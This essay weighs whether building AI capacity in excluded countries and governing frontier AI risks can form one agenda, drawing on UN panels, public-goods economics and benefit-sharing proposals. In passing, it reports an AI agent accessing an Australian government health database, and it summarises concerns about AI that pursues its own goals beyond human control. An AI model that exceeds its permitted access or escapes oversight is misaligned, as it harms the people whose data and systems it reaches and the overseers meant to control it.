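# Whether bridging the AI divide and governing AI risks can be one agenda

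## The AI divide, AI risks and four ways of joining them

The AI divide is the gap between countries in access to artificial intelligence (AI) and in the infrastructure, talent and institutions needed to use, shape and govern it. The gap is widest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Firms in the United States and China build almost all of these models, and most other countries have no effective say in how the firms build, test or release them. Many of these are developing countries, but some are rich.

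Governments and international bodies pursue two aims in response. One is capacity building, which means helping a country gain connectivity, computing power, data, skills or institutions for using and governing AI. The other is risk governance, which means setting up rules, tests, monitoring and agreements to prevent or limit harm from AI. Official texts often combine the two, as the UN General Assembly did in a 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI "for sustainable development". But governments can pursue either aim without the other, for example when one trains thousands of engineers but tests no frontier models, or when two rival powers agree on tests but train no one abroad.

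### What the divide consists of

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is a recent attempt to describe the divide. The General Assembly created the Panel in 2025 to give governments a regular scientific assessment of AI. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The preliminary report came out days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. The first full report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). The Panel records evidence and disagreement and does not prescribe policy. The General Assembly also confined it to non-military matters, so its evidence leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological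 misuse, which are among the dangers that most worry the frontier powers.

The Panel begins with the gap between those who have access to AI and those who do not, and adds three kinds of capacity. Infrastructure is the physical base for running AI systems, including computing power within a country's borders. Talent is the ability to train, attract and keep skilled people. Governance capacity is the ability of public bodies to understand, guide and regulate AI. A country may have access to AI but none of these capacities. Its hospitals and schools then use a foreign model that no official there can inspect or audit, on terms that the supplier can change. Developers have also begun to withhold some of their most capable models altogether. The Panel finds that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology.

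The Panel's figures for 2025 show that AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35, and those in all other countries combined 13. Of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, 75% was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so companies make many decisions about safeguards and release before any government sees them.

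Both measures are rough. The "notable" category includes many models well short of the frontier, and concentration is probably greater at the frontier itself. The computing figures cover only known clusters and record where a cluster is located, which may not be where its owner is based. Neither measure covers the supply chain, where the pattern is less lopsided. The Dutch firm ASML, the Taiwanese firm TSMC and the American firm Nvidia each have a share of 80% or more in one step of making advanced chips, so a country that builds few models can still be home to a firm that model builders depend on.

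### What the figure of 118 countries counts

The Panel repeats a figure often cited in discussions of the divide: 118 countries, mostly in the global South, "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". It credits the UN's trade and development agency, but the count goes back to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the UN formed in 2023.

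The Advisory Body took a sample of seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and those of the G20, both from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024
- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

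A country counted as a party if its government had endorsed the text. Membership of the European Union or the African Union alone did not count, and the sample left out regional agreements. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were party to none of the seven. They included 48 of the 54 states in the African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the Western European and Others group. Another 44 countries had endorsed only one or two.

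The choice of sample partly explains the figure. One of the seven texts was a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could be party to all of them, and the OECD and the G20 also restrict their membership. The Advisory Body left out three texts with far wider membership: a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The figure therefore measured absence from selective forums in mid-2024. The Advisory Body's members expected their analysis to be "outdated within months". The whole General Assembly has since created the Panel and the Global Dialogue, so the figure is now a poor description of AI diplomacy in general.

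Signing an agreement doesn't necessarily give a government influence either. A government could endorse the Bletchley Declaration and still have no way to check what a frontier developer told it. Many of the 75 countries outside the 118 are still excluded.

### Who has to act to prevent a harm

Much of the argument for joining the two aims rests on cross-border risk, which is harm in one country that arises from AI built, released or misused in another. Such risks differ in who has to act to prevent them, and economists' work on public goods helps describe these differences. A public good is something that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as safety from a contagious disease. Economists had long assumed that the amount of a public good available to everyone, *X*, is the sum of what each party contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From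 weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, *X* equals the smallest single contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, *X* equals the largest single contribution, and smaller ones add nothing.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, applied these rules to states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His clearest weakest-link case is disease eradication, because a disease that survives in one country has not been eradicated. Antibiotic resistance is similar, because careless prescribing in any country can produce a resistant strain that spreads worldwide. The polio vaccines were a best-shot case, because a private American charity paid for the research and the whole world could use the result.

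Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall further short under the best-shot rule than under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can rely on anyone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the same ordering.

However, a willing country still cannot act if it lacks the means, as Barrett's account of smallpox shows. Eradication cost roughly $100 million more than continued control would have, and it has been worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world. Yet some poor countries could not afford to eliminate smallpox at home. The countries where it was still endemic bore two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. Outside assistance came to about $100 million, only a third of it through compulsory contributions, and Barrett calls the voluntary part "miserly". The campaign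 nearly failed. It struggled to raise money despite such high returns, so rich states cannot be expected to pay for AI defences abroad merely because it would be in their interest.

The size of a weakest-link risk depends on the least protected participant, so protection is needed everywhere. Malicious software that spreads from badly defended networks would be an example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply the weakest-link idea to AI and conclude that every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI needs basic safety capabilities and monitoring.

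A few-actor risk is one that a small number of developers or states can create or prevent by their own decisions. The obvious example is the release of a dangerous frontier model. Preventing such a release is close to a best-shot problem, but it requires every capable developer to hold back, and one refusal would defeat the effort. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, devotes a chapter to this problem, which he calls mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do". Safety research, by contrast, can be a best shot, because one group can find a method that others then use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as work that rivals can share with little harm to their competitive position, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety.

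People who work on AI safety disagree about which kind of risk dominates. At a session of the 2026 AI summit in India, Jaan Tallinn, an investor and longtime funder of safety research, described the main danger as a "cut-throat race" inside the leading laboratories, according to Digital Watch's summary of the session, *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. At the same session, a Malaysian minister presented a safety network for Southeast Asia, which makes more sense if protection has to exist in many places. Blomquist and colleagues see both sides. They accept that most risks may originate in a handful of countries and worry that describing safety as a global public good could blur the responsibility of the developers and states with the most power to act.

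A capability's category can also change. The Advisory Body noted that any given AI system gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems get more expensive. Thousands of people may be able to do in a few years what only three or four firms can do this year. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, shorten that time.

### An example with five countries

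Suppose five countries have protection levels on a scale from 0 to 10: A has 7, B has 8, C has 6, D has 5 and E has 2. The leading AI developer is in country A. Assume that all five are only as safe as the least protected country whose actions affect the risk. All five countries affect a weakest-link risk, but only A affects a few-actor risk, or only A and B if B also has a frontier developer.

| Change | Common safety if all five matter | If only A matters | If A and B matter |
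|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| E rises from 2 to 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| E rises from 2 to 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| A rises from 7 to 9 | 2 | 9 | 8 |

With a weakest-link risk, raising E's safeguards from 2 to 5 makes all five countries safer by three points, while further safeguards in A achieve nothing. Raising E to 6 gains no more than raising it to 5, because D is now the weakest. With a few-actor risk, everyone's safety depends on a choice in A, and nothing that happens in E makes any difference. If B also builds frontier AI, extra caution in A helps only until A is as cautious as B. Even a narrow agreement therefore has a weakest-link problem, but among two countries instead of five.

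Suppose one point of protection costs $10 million in any country, and one point of common safety is worth $4 million to each of the five. E would stay at 2 on its own, because it would spend $10 million to gain $4 million. The five together gain $20 million from the same point, so if each contributes $2 million, each comes out $2 million ahead, including E. This arrangement is worthwhile for three points. A fourth would mean raising both D and E, at a cost of $20 million for a gain of $20 million. Beyond that, C would have to be raised too, and the cost would exceed the gain. The richer countries therefore have a self-interested reason to fund capacity in E, but only up to a level that may be well below what E needs for its own development.

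Suppose A's developer is deciding whether to publish its model's weights. Until it does, an attacker has to get past both the developer's safeguards, rated 7 for users everywhere, and the target country's own defences. If the stronger layer decides the outcome, every country is protected at 7, including E with its weak defences, except B, which is protected at 8. Common safety is therefore 7. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards. Each country then has only its own defences, and common safety drops to 2. The developer's decision to publish thus turns a few-actor risk into a weakest-link risk and gives A a direct interest in E's defences.

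Real safeguards stop less misuse than the example assumes. In its comparison of release methods, the United Nations Panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as greatest for proprietary models "but currently insufficient", and as "almost none" once the weights are open. The example also assumes that harm in one country spreads fully to the rest, but a fraud that works only through one country's mobile-money system may never leave it. Better protection there would be well worth having, but A could not justify paying for it on the grounds of its own safety.

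### Four ways of joining the two aims

At the launch of the Panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that governments and the public will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps progressing before countries agree on common rules (UN News, 2026). That is a reason to care about both aims, but it leaves open how to combine them, and "one agenda" can mean at least four different things.

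Governments can share a forum, discussing capacity and risk in the same series of meetings. The Advisory Body proposed a policy dialogue of this kind that would meet twice a year, with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. It believed that AI governance must be global to be effective. A forum is cheap and commits nobody to spend anything. Its particular danger is that it may lose specific safety commitments as its agenda or membership grows.

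The two aims can also share a programme and its funding. The Panel suggests national and regional AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks) and secondments of technical staff to regulators. A tester who can tell whether a model is unsafe in Amharic can probably also tell whether it is useful in Amharic, so one salary would support both development and safety. Other spending serves only one aim. A subsidised data centre, for example, may help local firms a great deal without protecting anyone. The claim that a programme serves both aims therefore needs checking for each budget line.

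A bargain joins two subjects in one negotiation so that a party can make a concession on one in exchange for a gain on the other. Diplomats call this issue linkage. *Cross-Cutting Issues* gives the standard precedent, the 1990 amendments to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendments provided compensation to developing countries for the added cost of giving up harmful chemicals. For AI, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines an international safety research project that would publish its safety findings for everyone but, to encourage states to join, license its commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members. Withholding the safety findings from non-members as well would strengthen the incentive to join, but it would leave non-members less protected, which is self-defeating wherever the risk is of the weakest-link kind.

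Lastly, states can create one institution with a standing mandate for both subjects. The proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would cover the distribution of benefits, the reduction of global risks and the process for making legitimate decisions in a single treaty, with separate protocols for urgent problems. In its preface to Barrett's chapter, the Task Force on Global Public Goods considered the general question and noted that having separate bodies for health, security and trade lets each build up expertise but also causes friction and missed opportunities. For example, it observed that smallpox eradication may have depended on a pause in Sudan's civil war that the World Health Organization had no power to bring about.

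A person can accept one of these without accepting the others. Someone might support a shared programme in which rich countries pay for cyber defence in Africa, but oppose a shared forum because they want talks on frontier testing to stay between the United States and China. A minister from an excluded country might welcome a common forum but reject a bargain, because she thinks her country's access to a general-purpose technology should not depend on signing rules that others wrote. Someone could also favour a single treaty whose protocols on benefits and on risks have different members and little to do with each other.

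Four broad positions have formed around these choices, and they differ partly because their holders have different risks in mind.

- One agenda: excluded countries share the risks of AI, so building their capacity and governing those risks should go forward as a single effort.
- A bargain: the countries that lead in AI should offer benefit sharing, meaning access to AI systems, computing power or the income from AI, and other countries should accept safety commitments in return.
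- A separate safety track: the few states and firms that build frontier AI should settle its gravest dangers among themselves, without waiting for agreement on development.
- Development first: countries on the wrong side of the divide should put adoption, skills and infrastructure ahead of frontier risks, which they did not create and which rules made elsewhere might turn into a barrier to their growth.

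## The case for one agenda: excluded countries share the risks

Supporters of one agenda mostly argue from exposure. Excluded countries have to live with the dangers of frontier AI, so they need the means to deal with them. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A few firms and states take the decisions about how to build, test and release frontier AI.
2. Some of the resulting harms cross borders.
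3. Excluded countries have less means than others to detect those harms, resist them and recover from them.
4. Closing the AI divide would supply those same means.
5. Governments should therefore pursue capacity building and risk governance together.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, made most of this argument in November 2026, ahead of an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported him as saying that models may come from a couple of places, but "the risk can travel anywhere and the capacity is not there".

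### The premises in their holders' words

Few people dispute that a small number of companies and governments make the main decisions about AI. Besides its figures on concentration, the United Nations Panel reports that developers largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu also set standards that everyone else has to follow, while the United States and the European Union lead in regulation. They use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been on the margins of the world economy. In their view, wealth brings influence over the rules and that influence helps to preserve the wealth, which leaves other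 countries in a cycle of dependency and exclusion. The European Union doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it builds few frontier models and yet its rules spread far beyond its borders. A large market can evidently give a government some say without a leading developer, but most excluded countries have neither.

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that one of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that he did so on the day the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio warned the Council about AI that works independently of human control, a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The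 News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Because Australia is rich and well governed, the case supports the claim that harms can cross borders, but not that poor countries suffer most from them.

The premise that excluded countries share the risks of AI holds for only some harms, because others depend heavily on each country's own institutions. The United Nations Panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but effects close to zero in Denmark.

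The Panel finds that the global South is "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because its resilience and capacity to limit damage are weak. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) accept that fewer people in Africa use AI but consider the risks there "potentially more severe given existing vulnerabilities and resource constraints". Only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. These figures describe countries' defences and don't measure the damage they suffer. A country with few networks needs fewer response teams, and lower use of AI also means fewer ways for it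 to fail.

The premise that closing the divide would supply the missing means carries most of the weight, because it turns two aims into one. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, put it most directly in Bridgetown. Safety and inclusion are inseparable, she argued, and a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people, as 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The five proposals from Segun and colleagues show what this could mean in practice:

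- a policy approach that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable first
- an African AI safety institute
- public AI literacy
- an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly forum on safety and security under the African Union

At the close of the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also called for support to help every country put these into practice, according to allAfrica (2026). Capacity building is therefore part of the safety framework he proposed. Gill added that countries could use the framework to build their own safety infrastructure, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

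### What governments asked for in September 2026

Two months earlier, AI had come up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Debate, the yearly speeches by national leaders at the UN General Assembly. Four years before that, only five delegations had raised it. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, asked who designs the technology, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who answers for the harm, as Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reported.

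The rise from 5 to 128 measures attention to AI, not agreement about it. US President Donald Trump also raised AI in his speech, but said his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control it, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards they had no adequate part in writing. She also warned against repeating the economic imbalances of past decades. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects other statements from the same week, which take varied positions.

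| Country | Main point on AI |
|---|---|
| Barbados | Every state should have the chance to shape the rules |
| DR Congo | Support for the UN's Global Dialogue and a capacity fund; AI infrastructure linked to cobalt and other minerals |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules; more processing of African minerals in Africa |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
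| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models and ways of using them |
| Pakistan | Calls to slow frontier AI deserve serious attention but must not become "a new form of gatekeeping" |
| Nigeria | Refusal to give up a technological future "to paranoia" |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance; limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents |

Most of these governments wanted a say in AI governance, AI capacity, or both. They cited sovereignty, growth and past injustice, and few made the full argument that AI endangers them and that they cannot defend themselves. That argument comes mainly from UN officials, scientists and researchers, with Mottley the clearest exception among heads of government. This matters for the politics of one agenda because a government that wants data centres for growth may join a forum on shared risk but lose interest once the talk turns to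 testing.

Two of the statements also go against risk governance itself. Nigeria and Argentina, both developing countries with little say over frontier AI, argued for fewer limits on it.

### Fairness and consent

Mottley told the General Assembly that AI will affect every state, so it "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her argument rests on fairness and doesn't depend on a country having weak defences. Whoever exposes others to a serious risk owes them a say in whether and how to take it, especially when most of the profit goes elsewhere. This applies to rich countries as much as poor ones. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, made a related complaint in September when he called for the capacity to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors".

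One objection is that the principle would give countries a say in too many decisions. An American decision on interest rates also affects every state, and no one thinks that Barbados should have a vote on it. Supporters can reply that frontier AI is different because some of the possible harms are irreversible, and a country cannot escape them by declining to use the technology. An agent got into the Australian government's database, for instance, and could have done so whether or not the government was a customer. This reply is stronger for the gravest risks than for ordinary ones, so it supports a say over dangerous releases better than a say over AI policy in general.

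If "consent" meant that all 193 UN members had to agree to a rule, any one of them could block it, and frontier development would continue in the meantime without anyone's consent. Mottley asked only for an opportunity to shape the rules, which a country can have even if its arguments don't prevail.

Liability offers another route to fairness. Asked in Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that a frontier laboratory should be liable when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should hold a "kill switch" to end the country's use of the laboratory's models in an emergency, and said that this power should be a condition of sale. The switch would help if a model that Barbados had bought began to misbehave, but it would not stop an agent run from another country. Only compensation would help then, and it would work only if the bank survived and a court could reach the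 developer. Argentina's proposal of limited liability would weaken the liability that Mottley wants. If a catastrophe were too large for anyone to pay for, fairness would require that the countries at risk have a say beforehand.

The fairness argument also depends on governments speaking for the people at risk, which they do not always do. Segun and colleagues observe that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and they report activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Zimbabwe and Uganda. Ugandan police said the cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Better AI capacity in such a state might protect citizens from foreign fraud but also expose them to their own police. Segun and colleagues' action plan puts the rights of the most vulnerable first, which would tie help to people's safety as well as the state's.

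Kayikwamba Wagner's warning about past imbalances adds a historical version of the argument. Okolo and Raji go further and describe reliance on imported AI as a modern form of "technological colonialism". If rich countries owe compensation for such imbalances, it could well include computing power and money. But they would owe just as much if frontier AI were perfectly safe, so this argument gives no reason to negotiate compensation and AI risks together.

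### Why frontier states might need the others

The arguments so far are about what the frontier powers should do for everyone else. A converse argument is based on the frontier powers' own interest. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) made this argument in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, when most work on catastrophic AI risk looked only at the United States, China and Europe. They take as their motto a warning by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that one badly governed country, company or technology sets the limit on how well the world can govern AI. They are concerned with global catastrophe rather than everyday harm in poorer countries. They ask whether events in countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that surpasses the best humans at high-level tasks, can plan and pursue its own goals, and does not share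 human values.

They identify three technical routes, all of them conditional. First, developers might train such a system on supercomputers or in rented data centres in one of these countries, where local law would determine what checks apply. Second, developers might continue to rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that get high ratings. Some of that work takes place in the global South, so governments there could set conditions for it. Third, someone in one of these countries might take an openly released powerful model and train it further into something more dangerous.

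The three routes are not equally convincing today. The data centre route is limited because little computing power lies outside the United States and China, though even that little could matter to a developer looking for lax rules. The data work route gives a government leverage only if the work cannot easily move, but a developer who dislikes one country's conditions can hire raters in another. Altered open-weight models are the most serious worry, because a person needs no special asset to make one.

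Leaks of this sort can be used to argue for exclusion as well as inclusion. If a single careless jurisdiction can endanger everyone, frontier states can try to help all jurisdictions become careful, or they can try to keep dangerous models and chips away from most of them. The second course looks cheaper, and it is what Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, had in mind when he warned of gatekeeping. The best reply in favour of inclusion is that restrictions only delay access, because a given level of capability gets cheaper every year, and countries will still need local safeguards once they have it.

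Legitimacy is another reason for frontier states to include the others. Guterres argued in Bridgetown that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. The practical argument is that governments are more likely to enforce rules they helped to write and less likely to see them as the work of a cartel. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), many of whose contributors are based in China, similarly argues that national measures struggle to constrain AI while "no nation can remain unaffected". It proposes a framework centred on the UN that would combine safety with inclusiveness. The United States disagrees, and its representative at the Security Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".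 If seeking universal legitimacy keeps the United States out of an agreement on frontier AI, that legitimacy will be of limited use, because the United States has the most frontier developers.

Minerals could also give some countries direct leverage, since a country that supplies something scarce can in principle set terms for it. The Congolese and South African statements both linked AI to minerals. But a mineral exporter that stops selling loses income at once, while its customers look for other suppliers. The South African minister also linked minerals to more processing and technological development in Africa, which is a demand about industry rather than the testing of models. More countries have votes, but votes are a weaker form of leverage. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. A majority of that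 size can pass resolutions and create panels, but it cannot oblige a private laboratory to delay a release.

Abungu and colleagues recognize that developing countries' influence could also work against safety. They describe how these countries changed international rules on climate change by arguing that a low-carbon transition would hinder growth, and on intellectual property by arguing that public health matters more than patents and similar rights. They ask what would happen if the same countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Nigeria's 2026 speech comes close to that view. It gives frontier states a reason to listen before such a view hardens, but it also shows that a larger role for excluded countries could make restraint harder to agree on.

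The converse argument also applies to different countries than the exposure argument does. India has engineers and a huge market, Congo has cobalt, and Singapore has skilled institutions. Barbados has none of these on a similar scale, though it may be just as exposed. A frontier power acting only from self-interest would court perhaps a dozen useful partners and attend to the least protected countries only where their weakness could spread.

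### From exposure to computing power

Suppose an AI agent run from abroad breaks into a Barbadian bank. The government would have been better off with an early warning from the developer that its agents had behaved this way before, a trained team to isolate the bank's systems, and some influence over the rules under which the developer tests its agents. Barbados's exposure to the risk supports its claim to all three. In Bridgetown, Guterres asked for something like such warnings when he said that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

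A national data centre would have done little for the bank, and the same is true of much else that would help close the AI divide. Okolo and Raji begin their account of the divide with schools, universities and connectivity, and cite a figure of 27% for the share of people in low-income countries with internet access. Connecting the rest would greatly help development, but it would also give attackers more people to reach. The premise that closing the divide supplies the missing means therefore holds for only part of the divide. Segun and colleagues list scarce computing power among Africa's problems, yet none of their five proposals is for a data centre.

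One good reply from supporters of one agenda is that safety institutes also need computing power, for example to run thousands of trials on a model in Amharic or Bajan Creole. Participants in Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies provide "a basic level of computing power" through regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. A shared pool would suit testing well because each country's testing needs are modest and intermittent. This argument does not extend to the computing power needed to train a frontier model.

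The more ambitious reply treats dependence itself as a cross-border risk. If hospitals, banks and tax offices run on a foreign model, the supplier or its government can harm a country by switching the model off. The United Nations Panel considers computing power within a country's borders increasingly necessary for autonomy, leverage and national security, and says wider access would weaken "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". This extends the argument from exposure to infrastructure, but only to the backup capacity a country needs to keep essential services running on a model that nobody can revoke. In practice, that means an open-weight model, which has weaker safeguards.

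A government can have a data centre in its capital and still depend on a foreign company to run it. Segun and colleagues describe plans by the Chinese firm Huawei to invest $430 million in African data centres, and they consider Chinese dominance of cloud services a problem for the continent's regulators. Advocates of large-scale computing power for excluded countries would do better to argue for it openly on grounds of growth or fairness, which do not require showing that each new cluster makes anyone safer.

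### From a voice to less harm

Including excluded countries in negotiations does not automatically make anyone safer. Their delegates may lack the technical staff to participate effectively, may represent governments that threaten their own citizens, or may ask for fewer safeguards, as two of them did in September. A rule that every state has shaped might also be weaker than one written by three well-informed regulators.

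The most persuasive reply is that people who live with a technology in other conditions notice failures that its makers do not. The Panel finds that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. It also warns that safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit threats such as an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might use mobile money platforms and local languages. In November the Panel published a brief that stressed the value of countries testing systems in their own languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. Segun and colleagues similarly argue that governance measures may fail to address the dangers Africa actually faces if African views are missing.

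This is a sound reason to expect that participation would reduce some harms, but testers and incident responders matter more for this than ministers do. If a Kenyan tester finds that a model helps fraudsters in Swahili, the finding reduces no harm until the developer fixes the model or the developer's own government insists on it. A say in the rules therefore helps only if the rules require someone to act on such reports. Liability of the kind that Mottley wants would give developers a reason to act. Supporters can also argue from fairness that people deserve a say in the risks they face even if it makes them no safer. That is a respectable position, but it gives up the claim that inclusion is a safety measure.

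### Why together?

Even if excluded countries have good claims both to protection and to a say, governments could meet those claims on separate tracks, with development banks paying for response teams while a smaller group negotiates over frontier models. Some of the demands also appear to conflict. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, said in a message to the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" and that its spread in the global South needed to speed up.

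The two halves of his message conflict less than they seem to, because they can concern different systems. A government can support slower development of the next frontier model and faster use of existing ones. Pakistan's position in September left room for this combination. Someone would have to decide which systems belong in each group, and excluded countries will want to be present for that decision.

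A better reason for joining the two aims is practical. Their shared work, such as testing in local languages, reporting incidents and training regulators, is useless to either side without the other. Testers abroad need access to models and a channel to the developers, which only risk governance can secure, and developers need findings that only trained people abroad can provide. Separate tracks would also strain small states. The same few officials in Bridgetown would have to cover both, and a government that cannot staff two sets of meetings will miss one.

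## The case for a bargain: benefits in return for safety commitments

Nigeria and Argentina argued at the UN in September 2026 for fewer limits on AI, so warnings about shared risk are unlikely to bring either into a safety agreement. Supporters of a bargain would offer such countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for accepting safety rules, so that neither side would have to adopt the other's priorities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats benefit sharing as an incentive for states not at the forefront of AI, while acknowledging that it also matters for other reasons.

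### Who gives what, who checks and what happens on breach

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) surveys three kinds of benefit that a frontier state or company can share: resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people; access to finished systems; and money from profits or taxes. It doesn't propose a single scheme. The reason Dennis and colleagues give for attaching conditions is a collective action problem. All states might gain if everyone kept to common safety standards, but each has a reason to ignore them, especially if it is trying to build up its own AI industry. A state that would lose the benefits by ignoring the standards has more reason to keep to them.

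The best-known scheme of this kind is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which US President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments. First, they would regulate frontier AI within their own borders to prevent catastrophes. Second, those that gained most from frontier AI would pay for programmes to spread the benefits, above all to members in the global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of models, help with adapting them, computing capacity to run them, training and cash. Third, members would work together to keep high-risk AI away from non-members, partly through controls on chip exports.

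A central organisation would set the standards and send inspectors, members would assess one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe worries that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. His scheme relies on the United States and its allies controlling the supply of chips. He accepts that if China builds an independent chip industry, the scheme would be much weaker without China's participation.

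*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies more on trade than on gifts. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual firms. To qualify, a state would have to adopt the international standards in its own law and show that it could enforce them. The state might, for example, license large training runs, the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Each state's own regulator would inspect its firms, so leading developers would not have to reveal their secrets to foreign inspectors. A state that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf.

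Participating states would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell chips to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Under most treaties, some government has to act to punish a violator, and each would rather leave it to another. Here the restrictions would already be in each member's law, and a government would have to act to lift them. But if one very large market left, others might follow.

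Certification can include help as well as penalties. International civil aviation has a similar system, and after an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a newer plan of this kind, in which a coalition of democracies would open its markets only to AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. It argues that export controls on chips work only for a time, because dangerous capabilities will need less and less computing power, but that developers everywhere will still want customers.

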